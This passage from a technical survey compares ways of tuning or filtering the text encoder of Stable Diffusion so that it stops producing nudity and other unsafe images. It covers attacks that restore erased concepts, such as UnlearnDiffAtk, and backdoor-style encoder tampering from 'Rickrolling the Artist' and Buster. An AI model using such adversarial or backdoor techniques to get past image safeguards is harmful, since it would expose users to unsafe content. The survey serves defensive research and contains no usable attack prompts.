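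The shared layers may well be the more important reason. Stable Diffusion 2 uses OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP that fills unused places with a neutral symbol instead of copies of the end marker. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports that the vectors for the end marker and the padding form a single cluster in SD v1.4 but separate clusters in version 2.1. When Poppi and colleagues tuned the encoder for SD v2.0, unsafe images fell from 36.9% to 17.2% on I2P and from 30.2% to 2.2% on ViSU, a larger reduction than with SD v1.4. If Safe-CLIP worked mainly through copies of the end marker, the reduction should have been smaller.

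Even so, the encoder could satisfy a loss on the pooled embedding by learning to give "handgun" little weight when it computes the end marker's vector. The row for "handgun" could then stay much as it was and still reach the denoiser. Similarly, the preservation losses can hold a harmless prompt's pooled embedding in place while the rows that specify its colours and objects drift. The low rate on ViSU suggests that leftover unsafe meaning seldom matters for prompts like those in the training data. Finding out how much it matters for other prompts would require training the same encoder with losses on all 77 rows and comparing the results.

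### SafeR-CLIP: the nearest safe alternative

Yousaf and colleagues argue that much of the damage Safe-CLIP causes comes from its choice of targets. ViSU gives each unsafe caption exactly one safe partner, and the two sometimes have little in common. For example, the target for a caption about a theft in a grocery store is a snowboarder in mid-air. The contrastive redirection loss makes this worse because it pushes the unsafe caption away from every other photograph in the batch, including any that would suit it better.

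Safe-CLIP is less accurate than the original CLIP at zero-shot classification, in which the model assigns an image to the class whose name has the closest embedding, without any training on those classes. Average accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 74.3% to 52.2%. Redirection accounts for only part of this loss. An encoder fine-tuned only on ViSU's safe pairs scored 67.3%, so about seven of the 22 points come from fine-tuning on this dataset, even without redirection.

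Their own method, SafeR-CLIP, keeps the preservation losses but chooses new targets. Before training, the original text encoder compares each unsafe caption with every safe caption in the dataset and picks the closest:

t̂ᵢ = the safe caption tⱼ with the highest cos(T₀(tᵢ\*), T₀(tⱼ))

In one example, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child. ViSU pairs it with a caption about a cake on a table next to fruit, while the search finds one about a child sitting at a table with some food. With the second pairing, the unsafe caption's embedding has a shorter distance to move, which should disturb the rest of the embedding space less.

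SafeR-CLIP also replaces the contrastive redirection loss. For the text encoder, the new loss is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(cos(T(tᵢ\*), V₀(vᵢ\*)) − cos(T(tᵢ\*), V₀(v̂ᵢ))))

where v̂ᵢ is the photograph that belongs to the new safe caption. The loss shrinks as the unsafe caption moves towards this photograph and away from its own unsafe image. The other photographs in the batch no longer push it anywhere. Training begins with the pairs whose captions are most alike and adds harder ones in the second and third epochs (passes through the data).

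SafeR-CLIP reached an average zero-shot accuracy of 60.2%, which is 8.0 points above Safe-CLIP but 14.1 points below the original CLIP. When Yousaf and colleagues added their changes one at a time, the new loss raised accuracy by 4.2 points, the nearest safe targets by 2.2 and the training schedule by 1.6. The new loss also raised the share of unsafe captions that retrieved the right safe photograph from 14.5% to 28.0%, and adding the nearest safe targets left it almost unchanged at 27.9%. The mismatched pairs did harm, but the other safe photographs in the batch seem to have done more.

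The largest gain came on NSFWCaps, a test set that Yousaf and colleagues built from 1,000 closely matched safe and unsafe pairs. There, SafeR-CLIP found the right safe photograph for 79.5% of unsafe captions, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP. This result probably overstates SafeR-CLIP's advantage, because the method looks for the nearest safe alternative and the test pairs were chosen to be close matches.

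In image generation, the two encoders performed almost equally well. With SD v1.4, the share of unsafe images on I2P fell from 37.1% to 16.1% with Safe-CLIP and 16.0% with SafeR-CLIP. On ViSU, it fell from 23.9% to 4.4% and 4.3%, respectively. The CLIPScore on harmless prompts was 0.231 for Safe-CLIP and 0.234 for SafeR-CLIP. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by some of the same researchers, later found that both encoders lose details of harmless prompts that CLIPScore doesn't capture. Neither encoder's original paper tested it on adversarial prompts.

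The eight-point difference in classification accuracy had little effect on the generated images, which is unsurprising because zero-shot classification depends on the image encoder and the pooled text embedding, and SD v1.4 uses neither. Some of the knowledge that SafeR-CLIP preserves may be in the image encoder, where it helps with image search and captioning but not image generation.

In Poppi and colleagues' test on I2P, Safe-CLIP did slightly better than a negative prompt (22.2% against 24.4%). In Yousaf and colleagues' newer test, two older safeguards, a negative prompt alone (12.3%) and SLD-Strong (12.1%), did clearly better than either tuned encoder (16%). Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP with different settings, generated three images per prompt instead of five, and used NudeNet only for sexual content and Q16 only for the other categories. Any of these choices could have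 contributed to the reversal. On present evidence, neither tuned encoder is reliably safer than a negative prompt, which needs no training.

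## What does adversarial training of the text encoder add?

A model that passes ordinary safety tests can still fail when someone searches for a prompt that gets around its protection. Zhang and colleagues used ESD to erase nudity from SD v1.4, then ran an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk, which brought nudity back for 73.24% of the test prompts. RECE counters this weakness with three rounds of searching and erasing. AdvUnlearn, which Zhang and colleagues developed, repeats such a search in each of its 1,000 training steps. They first tried training the denoiser, then chose to freeze it and train the text encoder instead.

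Adversarial training comes from image classification, where researchers make classifiers more robust by training them on images altered to fool them.

### A search inside each training step

AdvUnlearn solves one optimisation problem nested inside another:

minimise L_outer(θ, c\*) over θ

where c\* is the prompt c′, close to c, that minimises L_inner(θ, c′)

θ denotes the parameters being trained, and c is the concept's name. The inner step holds θ fixed and looks for a small change to the prompt that best revives the concept. L_inner is the gap between the current model's noise prediction for the changed prompt and the original model's noise prediction for the concept. A small gap means that the concept has returned. The change is made in embedding space, so it need not match any real word. It is used only to give the outer step a hard example.

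The outer step then adjusts θ so that the model avoids the concept even on this example. After that, the old example may no longer work, so the next iteration searches again from a random start.

The outer loss has two terms:

L_outer(θ, c\*) = L_ESD(θ, c\*) + γ · E‖ε_θ(z, r) − ε_old(z, r)‖²

The first term is ESD's loss, with the hard example in place of the concept's plain name. The second, the retain term, averages over harmless prompts r and penalises any difference between the new and original noise predictions. The weight γ is 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

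The harmless prompts come from a retain set of 243 prompts, all of the form "a photo of [object]". Zhang and colleagues took the object names from COCO and used a large language model to remove prompts that could interfere with the erasure. When the target is an object, the filter removes prompts containing its name or synonyms. For nudity, it must also remove prompts that focus on clothing or the body, because these can produce a nude image even when they don't specify nudity.

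The filter reduced the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded from 38.03% to 21.13% with COCO names, and from 51.41% to 45.07% with names from ImageNet, another image collection. The FID stayed between 18.85 and 19.34 in all four cases, so the choice of harmless prompts affected safety far more than it affected image quality as measured by FID.

All 243 prompts name an object, but none specifies a colour, a number or a position, so the retain term does not directly protect these details. This may be one reason for the 17.3% drop in AdvUnlearn's TIFA score reported in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

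### From the denoiser to the text encoder

Zhang and colleagues built the method up in stages and tested each stage on nudity with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses a different loss from the one used in the search during training.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SD v1.4 | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
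| AdvUnlearn (adds the retain term) | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adversarial training alone made the denoiser much harder to attack but visibly worsened its images for harmless prompts. Adding the retain term restored most of the image quality but lost most of the safety gain. Together, they lowered ESD's attack success rate by only about eight percentage points.

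Applying ESD to the text encoder without adversarial training lowered the rate to 3.52%, but an FID of 59.10 means that the model had become poor at drawing ordinary scenes. AdvUnlearn, also applied to the text encoder, had a much better FID of 19.34, with a rate of 21.13%.

The fairest comparison is between the two AdvUnlearn rows, which apply the same kind of loss to different parts of the model. The encoder version has a slightly better FID and about a third of the other version's attack success rate. Most of the percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 142, so the counts would be 30 successful attacks for the encoder version and 92 for the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

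AdvUnlearn looks better on FID than on CLIPScore, however. Its CLIPScore on harmless prompts was 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the original model and 0.302 for ESD on the denoiser. SalUn, a weight edit that Zhang and colleagues criticise for reducing image quality, scored 0.287. Attacks succeeded less often against SalUn (11.27%), and only its FID of 33.62 was clearly worse than AdvUnlearn's.

Tests with different retain weights (γ) help to separate safety gains from the effects of lost quality. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63% and the CLIPScore from 0.282 to 0.300. At γ = 0.7, images match prompts almost as well as they do with ESD on the denoiser, and the attack success rate is half as high. Tuning the encoder therefore seems to offer a better trade-off, even if the headline attack success rate of 21.13% is partly due to weaker image–text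 matching.

### What the comparison leaves open

The table has no row for a text encoder trained with ESD's loss and the retain term but without the inner search, which is the comparison needed to measure how much the adversarial part adds. Plain ESD applied to the encoder was already harder to attack than AdvUnlearn, so the retain term may account for the recovery in image quality, and the inner search may contribute little.

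There is some indirect evidence that adversarial training makes the text encoder safer. AdvUnlearn normally takes 30 steps to find each hard example. A fast variant takes one, which cuts the time per iteration from 78.57 to 12.13 seconds on a single workstation graphics card, or from about 22 hours to three and a half over 1,000 iterations. With the fast variant, the attack success rate rose to 28.87% and the FID to 19.92. The more thorough search therefore produced a safer encoder, but the difference was about 11 prompts in one test.

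The form of the hard example had a larger effect. The default puts the extra numbers in front of the concept's name. The attack success rate was 36.63% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the name with these numbers, and 45.07% when they added the numbers to the name's own vectors. But these two versions had higher CLIPScores (0.298 and 0.299), so part of the difference may just reflect the same trade-off between safety and quality.

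The experiments also don't show that the encoder is the best place to intervene against every kind of misuse. Every attack in the paper works through the prompt, so none of them tests misuse that starts from an uploaded picture.

*AEGIS* (2026) uses an inner search similar to AdvUnlearn's but trains the denoiser. *EraseFlow* (2025) combines AdvUnlearn's encoder with a denoiser from which another method has erased the concept. The combination blocked the adversarial concept, but its images matched prompts slightly less well, so *EraseFlow* tuned the encoder for ten more epochs to counter this.

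Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, found that protections in the encoder and the denoiser can reinforce each other. When they added an encoder tuned by their own method, HiRM, to a FLUX model with a denoiser tuned by ESD, the success rate on one set of adversarial prompts fell from 41.05% to 12.63%, and CLIPScore barely changed (0.307 to 0.306). An operator who controls the whole model can therefore protect both components.

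### Styles and objects

AdvUnlearn erased an artist's style or a single kind of object better than it erased nudity. The table compares it with ESD applied to the denoiser, again under UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Erased concept | AdvUnlearn: attack success rate | ESD: attack success rate | AdvUnlearn: FID | ESD: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 36% | 16.96 | 18.71 |
| Church | 6% | 60% | 18.06 | 20.95 |
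| Parachute | 14% | 58% | 17.78 | 21.40 |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 26% | 17.92 | 24.81 |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 48% | 17.26 | 18.12 |

The object tests used 50 prompts each, so 6% is three prompts and small differences mean little, but the gaps between the two methods are much larger. AdvUnlearn also lost less quality here than it did for nudity, with CLIPScores between 0.305 and 0.308. The low success rates depend on the attack, however. An attack that optimises an embedding directly succeeded 24% to 48% of the time on the same five concepts.

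ScissorHands, a weight edit, was as hard to attack as AdvUnlearn on churches (6%) and harder on garbage trucks (2%), but its FID was above 67 for both. For nudity, its FID reached 128.53, and it drew similar pictures whatever the prompt. AdvUnlearn erased more selectively, drawing a parking lot from "garbage truck in a parking lot" and a desert from "parachute in a desert landscape". It also drew a baby in a pond from "baby tench in a pond", because removing one word can change what the others mean.

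Nudity is probably harder than churches because many different words can suggest it, whereas a church is usually named in the prompt. Lee and colleagues describe nudity as an abstract concept that often emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of visible skin.

### How many layers need training?

Earlier research had found that editing the first layer of the text encoder was enough to change what a model generates. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this also holds under attack by training only the first N layers and varying N. Training one layer gave satisfactory results for styles and objects. For nudity, the first few layers were not enough, and the encoder became more robust as they trained more layers. The CLIPScore fell slightly as N grew.

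Lee and colleagues' results make it less likely that the first layer itself is the obstacle. They began with Diff-QuickFix, an older method that edits part of the first layer with a direct calculation. On 931 I2P prompts, it lowered the share of nude images from 24.81% to 7.09%, but it also lowered the CLIPScore on harmless prompts from 0.310 to 0.273. Pushing the first layer's output for nudity-related prompts in random directions lowered the share to 0.75% and the CLIPScore to 0.187, a score at which the model is close to useless.

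HiRM also changes only the first layer, but it computes its loss on the output of the last layer. Lee and colleagues argue that the early layers hold features that many concepts share, while the last layer represents the meaning of the whole prompt. A loss on the last layer should therefore target the concept more precisely. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 22.54% of the time against one version of HiRM and 19.01% against the other. The two versions had CLIPScores of 0.304 and 0.306, respectively, compared with 0.315 for the original model.

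Those rates are close to AdvUnlearn's, even though HiRM uses neither adversarial training nor a retain set. But the test set-ups differ. The attack succeeded against the original model 78.17% of the time in Lee and colleagues' tests and 100% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues' success rate against ESD is almost the same as Zhang and colleagues' (74.65% against 73.24%), but their rate against UCE is less than half as high (35.21% against 79.58%). These results suggest that training one layer with a suitable loss can make nudity much harder to bring back, but they don't establish that HiRM and AdvUnlearn are equally robust.

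### Training through the denoiser

Safe-CLIP and AdvUnlearn both tune the text encoder, but they use different training targets. Safe-CLIP trains the encoder to map each unsafe caption to the original embedding of a safe caption, without running the denoiser. AdvUnlearn feeds the encoder's output into the frozen denoiser, compares the resulting noise prediction with ESD's target, and passes the error back through the denoiser to adjust the encoder. Any embedding that produces the target prediction therefore satisfies AdvUnlearn's objective.

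AdvUnlearn's loss depends on all 77 rows of the prompt embedding, which are what the denoiser uses, whereas Safe-CLIP's losses appear to depend on the pooled embedding. Rows that affect the picture more also count for more in AdvUnlearn's loss. Unsafe meaning that has spread into the rows of harmless words therefore affects the loss too.

The method also needs much less data than Safe-CLIP, only the concept's name and the retain prompts. But each AdvUnlearn encoder in these experiments erases a single concept, while one round of Safe-CLIP training covers many. AdvUnlearn training is also slow because it runs the denoiser repeatedly, and its loss depends on how that particular denoiser responds to text.

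Freezing the denoiser also limits what the loss can achieve. ESD normally trains the denoiser to produce the target noise prediction. When ESD trains the encoder instead, it can only change the embedding that the denoiser receives, and there may be no embedding that makes the frozen denoiser produce exactly that target. Training the encoder to get close could require large changes that also affect harmless prompts. That would help explain the FID of 59.10, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

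### Does this loss disturb safe prompts?

Hu and colleagues raise a related objection to AdvUnlearn. They argue that ESD's loss, which was designed for the denoiser, still changes the denoising process substantially when it is used to train the text encoder, even for safe prompts. Their method, SafeText, compares embeddings and does not use the denoiser during training.

To test the objection, they generated pictures from the same prompt and starting noise with the original and the protected model. They measured how different the two pictures looked using LPIPS, a score based on a neural network's features, where 0 means no difference. On COCO captions, AdvUnlearn scored 0.512, about the same as ESD on the denoiser (0.502). On harmless prompts from Civitai, a site where people share prompts for image generators, it scored 0.669 against ESD's 0.510. Stable Diffusion 2.1, their example of a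 model retrained on safe data, also scored 0.669. By this measure, AdvUnlearn changed the pictures for Civitai prompts as much as switching to a different version of Stable Diffusion did.

The FID showed the same pattern. AdvUnlearn scored 48.6 on COCO and 84.3 on Civitai, against 47.2 and 55.8 for ESD. Hu and colleagues used the original model's images as the reference, so these values aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues'.

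These results support the claim that AdvUnlearn disturbs safe prompts, but they are weaker evidence about why. LPIPS counts every visible change as damage, even a dog facing the other way. More importantly, AdvUnlearn and SafeText differ in their training data as well as their loss. AdvUnlearn's retain set contains 243 short prompts with object names from COCO, and the method did best on COCO captions. SafeText was trained on 30,000 safe prompts from Civitai. Its LPIPS was about 0.21 on all three of Hu and colleagues' test sets, so its advantage isn't limited to familiar prompts, but a broader retain set might have helped AdvUnlearn narrow the gap. Training AdvUnlearn with SafeText's safe prompts would show how much of the damage comes from the loss.

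*TEA* (Farashah, Shi et al., 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that the encoder needs a loss from the denoiser. The method uses 250 pairs of prompts, each with an unsafe prompt and a safe version of a similar scene. A small second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the token vectors of unsafe prompts from those of safe ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Another loss keeps the safe prompts' vectors close to their original directions. This is also adversarial training, but the encoder trains against a classifier rather than a search for prompts that revive the concept.

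On three existing sets of adversarial prompts, the average attack success rate was 1.14% for TEA and 1.38% for AdvUnlearn, a negligible difference. Both are far below 21.13% because these prompts were not tailored to the protected model. TEA had a higher CLIPScore (30.72 against 29.17, on a scale of 0 to 100) and a slightly lower FID (13.96 against 14.37, on a different scale from Zhang and colleagues'). It also did better than AdvUnlearn under UnlearnDiffAtk, which tailors its prompts to the protected model. Farashah and colleagues report training times of about 5 seconds for TEA and 15 hours for AdvUnlearn.

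When they applied the discriminator only to the words that name the concept, the success rate on one of the three prompt sets rose from 1.20% to 28.30%, presumably because the unsafe meaning survived in the vectors of other words. AdvUnlearn avoids this by training on the denoiser's response to the whole embedding, and TEA by training on the vector of every word. For nudity on SD v1.4, covering the whole prompt may matter more than running the denoiser or searching for hard examples.

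## Can an encoder be made safe simply by moving unsafe embeddings away?

TEA is one of several methods that tune the text encoder using only text, without running the denoiser. Others also use no discriminator. They train the encoder with two losses: one keeps the embeddings of harmless prompts where the original encoder put them, and the other moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts elsewhere. These methods differ mainly in where they try to move the unsafe embeddings, and SafeText specifies no destination.

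### SafeText: distance without a destination

Hu and colleagues train the encoder to minimise

L = mean ‖T(p) − T₀(p)‖ + λ · mean |cos(T(u), T₀(u))|

where p is a safe prompt, u an unsafe one, T₀ the original encoder, T the tuned one and λ a weight of 0.2. The first term is the distance between a safe prompt's new and old embeddings. The second is smallest when an unsafe prompt's new embedding is at right angles to its old one.

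The training prompts come from a collection of 7.9 million that users posted on Civitai, each with an unsafe level from 0 to 32. Hu and colleagues treated prompts at level 1 or below as safe and prompts above level 8 as unsafe, provided a text classifier agreed, and sampled 30,000 of each. Prompts between the two limits are in neither set, so the encoder isn't trained directly on borderline requests.

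Experiments guided the choice of distance measures. For safe prompts, Euclidean distance preserved the pictures much better than cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. For unsafe prompts, a cosine term removed more nudity than a Euclidean one. Rotating an unsafe embedding by 90 degrees also worked better than reversing it.

Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment without training that helps explain these results. They changed either the direction or the length of embeddings from the original encoder, with the same limit on the size of each change. With a limit of 20, changing the direction removed 99.3% of the nudity, while changing the length removed only 35.7%. Both kinds of change also considerably altered the images produced from safe prompts. Removing nudity is therefore easy if the effect on safe prompts doesn't matter, but it is difficult to change the direction of only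 the unsafe embeddings.

The table compares SafeText with three older methods on SD v1.4. The removal rate is the average share of exposed body parts detected by NudeNet that disappear from a prompt's image. U-Prompt is a set of 1,000 short captions of sexual images. LPIPS and FID compare the protected model's images for COCO captions with the original model's.

| Method | Part tuned | Removal, I2P | Removal, U-Prompt | LPIPS | FID |
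|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeText | Text encoder | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.218 | 28.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0.960 | 0.888 | 0.512 | 48.6 |
| MACE | Denoiser | 0.908 | 0.904 | 0.522 | 53.9 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 0.867 | 0.839 | 0.502 | 47.2 |

On the other two sets of safe prompts, SafeText had FIDs of 32.4 and 31.5, again the best in the comparison. Its lead over AdvUnlearn on I2P is small and was measured on the 229 prompts that GPT-4o judged unsafe. Its lead on U-Prompt is more convincing. Neither test set comes from Civitai, so SafeText's success does not depend on familiar wording. But SafeText had far more unsafe text to learn from than AdvUnlearn, which starts from only the concept's name.

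### What does an unsafe prompt turn into?

Requiring the new embedding to be at right angles to the original puts almost no constraint on the resulting image. In a space of 768 dimensions, 767 independent directions are at right angles to any given vector, and SafeText's loss has the same value for all of them. The tuned encoder could turn an unsafe prompt into a clothed portrait, a landscape or an embedding unlike any in the denoiser's training. Even a model that produced only meaningless blurs would have a removal rate of 100%, so the removal rate can't be used to tell which of these happened.

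The first term of the loss discourages changes that would disturb safe prompts, so the harmless words in an unsafe prompt may keep part of their effect. Hu and colleagues show sample pictures, but they measure only nudity for unsafe prompts, not whether the harmless content survives. This gap matters most for mild requests. One of their unsafe examples is "A beautiful blonde woman in a corset posing", and a user who typed that could reasonably expect a picture of a clothed woman, which SafeText's loss does nothing to encourage.

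The formula also treats a prompt's embedding as a single vector. If this is the pooled embedding, SafeText has the same weakness as Safe-CLIP, because the denoiser uses other vectors. If it is all 77 rows joined together, the loss covers everything the denoiser uses, but the joined vector could end up at right angles to the original while the row for an unsafe word hardly moves, because the rows' contributions can cancel out.

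### DES: a distant target, minus nudity

Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, give every unsafe prompt a target. Their method, DES (Distorting Embedding Space), uses 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from an existing dataset but ignores the pairing. For each unsafe prompt, it searches all the safe prompts for the one whose embedding s is least similar. It then subtracts the direction of "nudity":

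t = s − α · n / ‖n‖

Here n is the original embedding of the word "nudity" and α is 200. The subtraction is necessary because even the least similar safe prompts had a positive similarity to "nudity". The training loss has three parts:

L_unsafe = mean [1 − cos(T(u), t)]

L_nudity = 1 − cos(T("nudity"), T₀(""))

L_safe = mean [(1 − cos(T(p), T₀(p))) + (1 − cos(T(p) + α · n / ‖n‖, T₀(p)))]

The first loss term moves each unsafe prompt to its target. The second gives the word "nudity" the embedding of an empty prompt, which is meant to stop attacks that extract the concept's vector and build prompts from it. The third keeps safe prompts in place. Its second half adds the nudity direction to a safe prompt's new embedding before comparing it with the old one. Ahn and Jung included this to hold clearly safe prompts firmly while letting prompts that already resemble "nudity" move more. But this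 half is smallest when the safe prompt's embedding has shifted away from "nudity", so the formula slightly distorts harmless prompts.

The total loss is 0.3 · L_safe + 0.7 · (L_unsafe + L_nudity), and training takes 90 seconds. On SD v1.5, the average ASR over four sets of adversarial prompts fell from 78.04% to 0.52%, compared with 1.44% for AdvUnlearn. On I2P, NudeNet detections fell from 851 to 16, of which 12 were feet or armpits. FID improved slightly, from 16.57 to 15.44, while CLIPScore fell from 26.46 to 25.52.

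*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* repeated the comparison on SD v1.4 with five sets of prompts. (Its own method, SAGE, builds on DES.) The average ASR was 1.0% for DES and 0.4% for AdvUnlearn, which reverses the earlier order, though both rates are very low. DES kept its advantage in CLIPScore (25.5 against 23.9). DES seems about as safe as AdvUnlearn and less harmful to ordinary pictures, even though its training never involves the denoiser.

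### Is distance enough?

Ahn and Jung expected that moving unsafe prompts further away would make the encoder safer, and tested this by changing the targets. The table gives the average ASR over the same four sets of adversarial prompts.

| Target for each unsafe prompt | ASR | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar safe prompt | 54.13% | 17.02 | 26.32 |
| Random safe prompt | 44.39% | 16.61 | 25.82 |
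| Least similar safe prompt | 38.50% | 17.25 | 25.75 |
| Least similar, minus "nudity" (α = 100) | 9.10% | 15.72 | 26.00 |
| Least similar, minus "nudity" (α = 200) | 0.52% | 15.44 | 25.52 |
| Least similar, minus "nudity" (α = 350) | 0.50% | 16.77 | 24.86 |

Distance helped, but even the most distant safe prompts left the ASR at 38.50%. Subtracting "nudity" lowered it much more. The last three rows also change the loss for safe prompts, because α appears there too. A separate test removed α from that loss but kept the subtraction, and the ASR was 1.76%, so the subtraction accounts for nearly all of the gain.

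SafeText works without such a target, but its loss compares an unsafe prompt's new embedding with the old one, which contains the unsafe meaning. Reducing the similarity to zero should therefore remove much of that meaning along with everything else. A real caption about zebras removes less of it, since the caption still has some similarity to "nudity". Safety seems to depend on how much of the unsafe direction remains, which can only be roughly judged from the distance to the old position.

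Keeping the embeddings of safe prompts in place is just as important as moving unsafe ones away. When Ahn and Jung trained with L_unsafe alone, the ASR was only 0.35%, but the FID rose to 106.34 and the CLIPScore fell to 9.63, so the model no longer followed ordinary prompts. Adding L_safe lowered the FID to 15.77, while the ASR rose to 1.01%. Adding L_nudity then lowered the ASR to 0.52%, a small gain by comparison.

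### Buster: unsafe meaning as a trigger

Buster adapts the backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to have a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, sets off. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) showed that a tampered text encoder could make Stable Diffusion generate something other than what the prompt described. The paper also suggested using backdoors for safety, with words related to nudity as the triggers.

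In that version, the tuned encoder learns to embed a prompt containing a trigger word as the original encoder would embed the same prompt without that word. A second loss keeps the embeddings of all other prompts unchanged. The goal is close to Safe-CLIP's, but this method cleans a prompt by deleting a word, and it needs only a list of words and some ordinary English text. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) applied the same idea to people's names, replacing each with a neutral phrase.

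Struppek and colleagues illustrated the safety use with a few pictures but did not measure how much nudity it removed. Its main weakness, they noted, is that a prompt about taking a shower may still produce nudity, although it contains none of the listed words. The method can also wrongly affect a harmless prompt that contains a listed word, such as one for a sign that forbids naked running.

In *Buster*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) use unsafe meaning as the trigger, training the encoder to give every unsafe prompt the embedding of "A photo of a cute cat". To help it recognise meaning and not just words, they added pairs of prompts that share words but differ in intent, such as a rule against running naked in the park and a description of someone doing it. They also generated extra unsafe examples from the prompts they had collected. To do this, they repeatedly adjusted token sequences,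 with some random noise, so that their embeddings resembled those of known unsafe prompts. These sequences don't need to be readable, since only the encoder uses them. Training takes less than five minutes.

On sexual prompts from I2P, Buster removed 92.1% of the images that NudeNet flagged, compared with 88.6% for ESD. Buster's FID on COCO was 17.86, compared with 17.04 for the original model. Zhao and colleagues also report 100% removal on prompts from the web forum 4chan. However, the other methods' rates on that test are nearly all multiples of one seventh, so the result may be based on as few as seven unsafe images.

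Training used 80% of each set of unsafe prompts, and testing used the rest, which were very similar to the training prompts. A separate dataset with 33 prompts per category is a better guide to how the method handles unfamiliar prompts. Removal rates there were lower, ranging from 78.8% for illegal activity to 97.0% for harassment, with 87.9% for sexual content.

The cat images also show that the encoder did not replace the whole meaning of a prompt. A prompt about undressed strangers reading in a library produced a cat in a library, and one about three naked runners produced three running cats, so the setting and the number survived. Consistent with this, sexual prompts from I2P had an average similarity to the target embedding of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. Keeping the library is harmless, but unsafe details could survive in the same way.

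### Choosing a destination

Safe-CLIP moves an unsafe caption's embedding to that of its paired safe caption, and SafeR-CLIP moves it to that of the nearest safe one. With the methods above, that makes five choices of target, counting Buster's single shared target separately from DES's many distant ones.

| Destination | Method | What the user probably sees | Training data | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
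| Paired safe caption | Safe-CLIP | The same scene without the unsafe part, if the pair matches | 165,000 sets of two captions and two images | Prompts near badly matched pairs |
| Nearest safe caption | SafeR-CLIP | A similar harmless scene | The same sets, paired again | Safety, if the target is too close to the unsafe prompt |
| Distant safe prompt, minus "nudity" | DES | Often an unrelated scene | 6,911 safe and 6,911 unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts about the body |
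| One fixed prompt | Buster | A cat, sometimes in the requested setting | A few hundred to a few thousand unsafe prompts, generated variants and ordinary captions | Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones |
| None | SafeText | Unspecified | 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts | Borderline prompts, with unpredictable results |

A nearby target is the most useful for someone who wrote an unsafe prompt by accident, because it preserves most of the request. Using a cat as the target is less helpful, but it shows that the safeguard has intervened. Zhao and colleagues suggest using different objects for different kinds of harm, or replacing the picture with a refusal message. But such a clear signal also shows hostile users which prompts the encoder has caught.

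DES's results are harder to predict. Ahn and Jung report that, with DES, adversarial prompts produced a painting of a fox and scenes of gardens. But when an I2P prompt named the actor Tom Holland, the image still showed him with DES, while AdvUnlearn produced something unrelated. Ahn and Jung also found that the embeddings of some I2P prompts barely moved, which they attribute to the many harmless prompts in that set.

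Yousaf and colleagues chose nearby targets because a shorter move should do less damage. DES's own experiment partly supports this, with a CLIPScore of 26.32 for the nearest targets and 25.75 for the most distant ones. But the difference is small, and the nearest targets left the ASR at 54.13%. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP, which use closer targets than DES, did worse on both measures. Their average ASRs were 38.1% and 35.1% and their CLIPScores were 22.3 and 22.4, compared with 1.0% and 25.5 for DES.

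That comparison isn't entirely fair, because Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP cover twenty kinds of content and this version of DES covers only one. Ahn and Jung also trained DES on violence and illegal activity, with 8,931 more pairs. The FID rose from 15.44 to 19.10 and the CLIPScore fell to 24.90. The encoder in this broader version learns to erase the meaning of the phrase "nudity, blood, politics", which could weaken harmless prompts about elections or blood donation.

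Some of DES's training examples are also questionable. One of its unsafe prompts is about a historical document that mentions women punished as prostitutes, and DES pairs it with a safe prompt about granola bars in a hiker's backpack. A picture of the document would be harmless, so training on this pair teaches the encoder to distort a legitimate request.

Ahn and Jung looked for damage to harmless prompts that resemble "nudity". Among COCO captions, the quarter most similar to the word lost 0.84 points of CLIPScore and the least similar quarter lost 0.99, so the captions closest to the word were not damaged more on average. Some individual captions still lost much more. The score for "A shirtless man in a hat making lunch" fell from 30.34 to 22.06, and the score for a caption about a school bus at a railway crossing fell from 28.91 to 24.34.

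## How does a trained sanitiser clean an embedding token by token?

Embedding Sanitizer, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024 and revised in 2025, places a separate network of 43 million parameters between the text encoder and the denoiser. It leaves the encoder frozen, whereas Safe-CLIP, AdvUnlearn and SafeText all retrain it. The network estimates the unsafe part of each token's vector in the prompt embedding and subtracts it. One network covers all seven I2P categories and adds almost no time to image generation.

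### A component and a score for each token

The module has two parts. E-Net, a transformer with six layers, takes the prompt embedding and produces a further vector of 768 numbers for each token, called the toxic component. S-Net, a much smaller network with two layers, turns each toxic component into a score from 0 to 1. The cleaned vector for token i is

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ − α · sᵢ · eᵢ

where xᵢ is the encoder's vector, eᵢ the toxic component, sᵢ the score and α a strength that the operator chooses. The default strength is 3.

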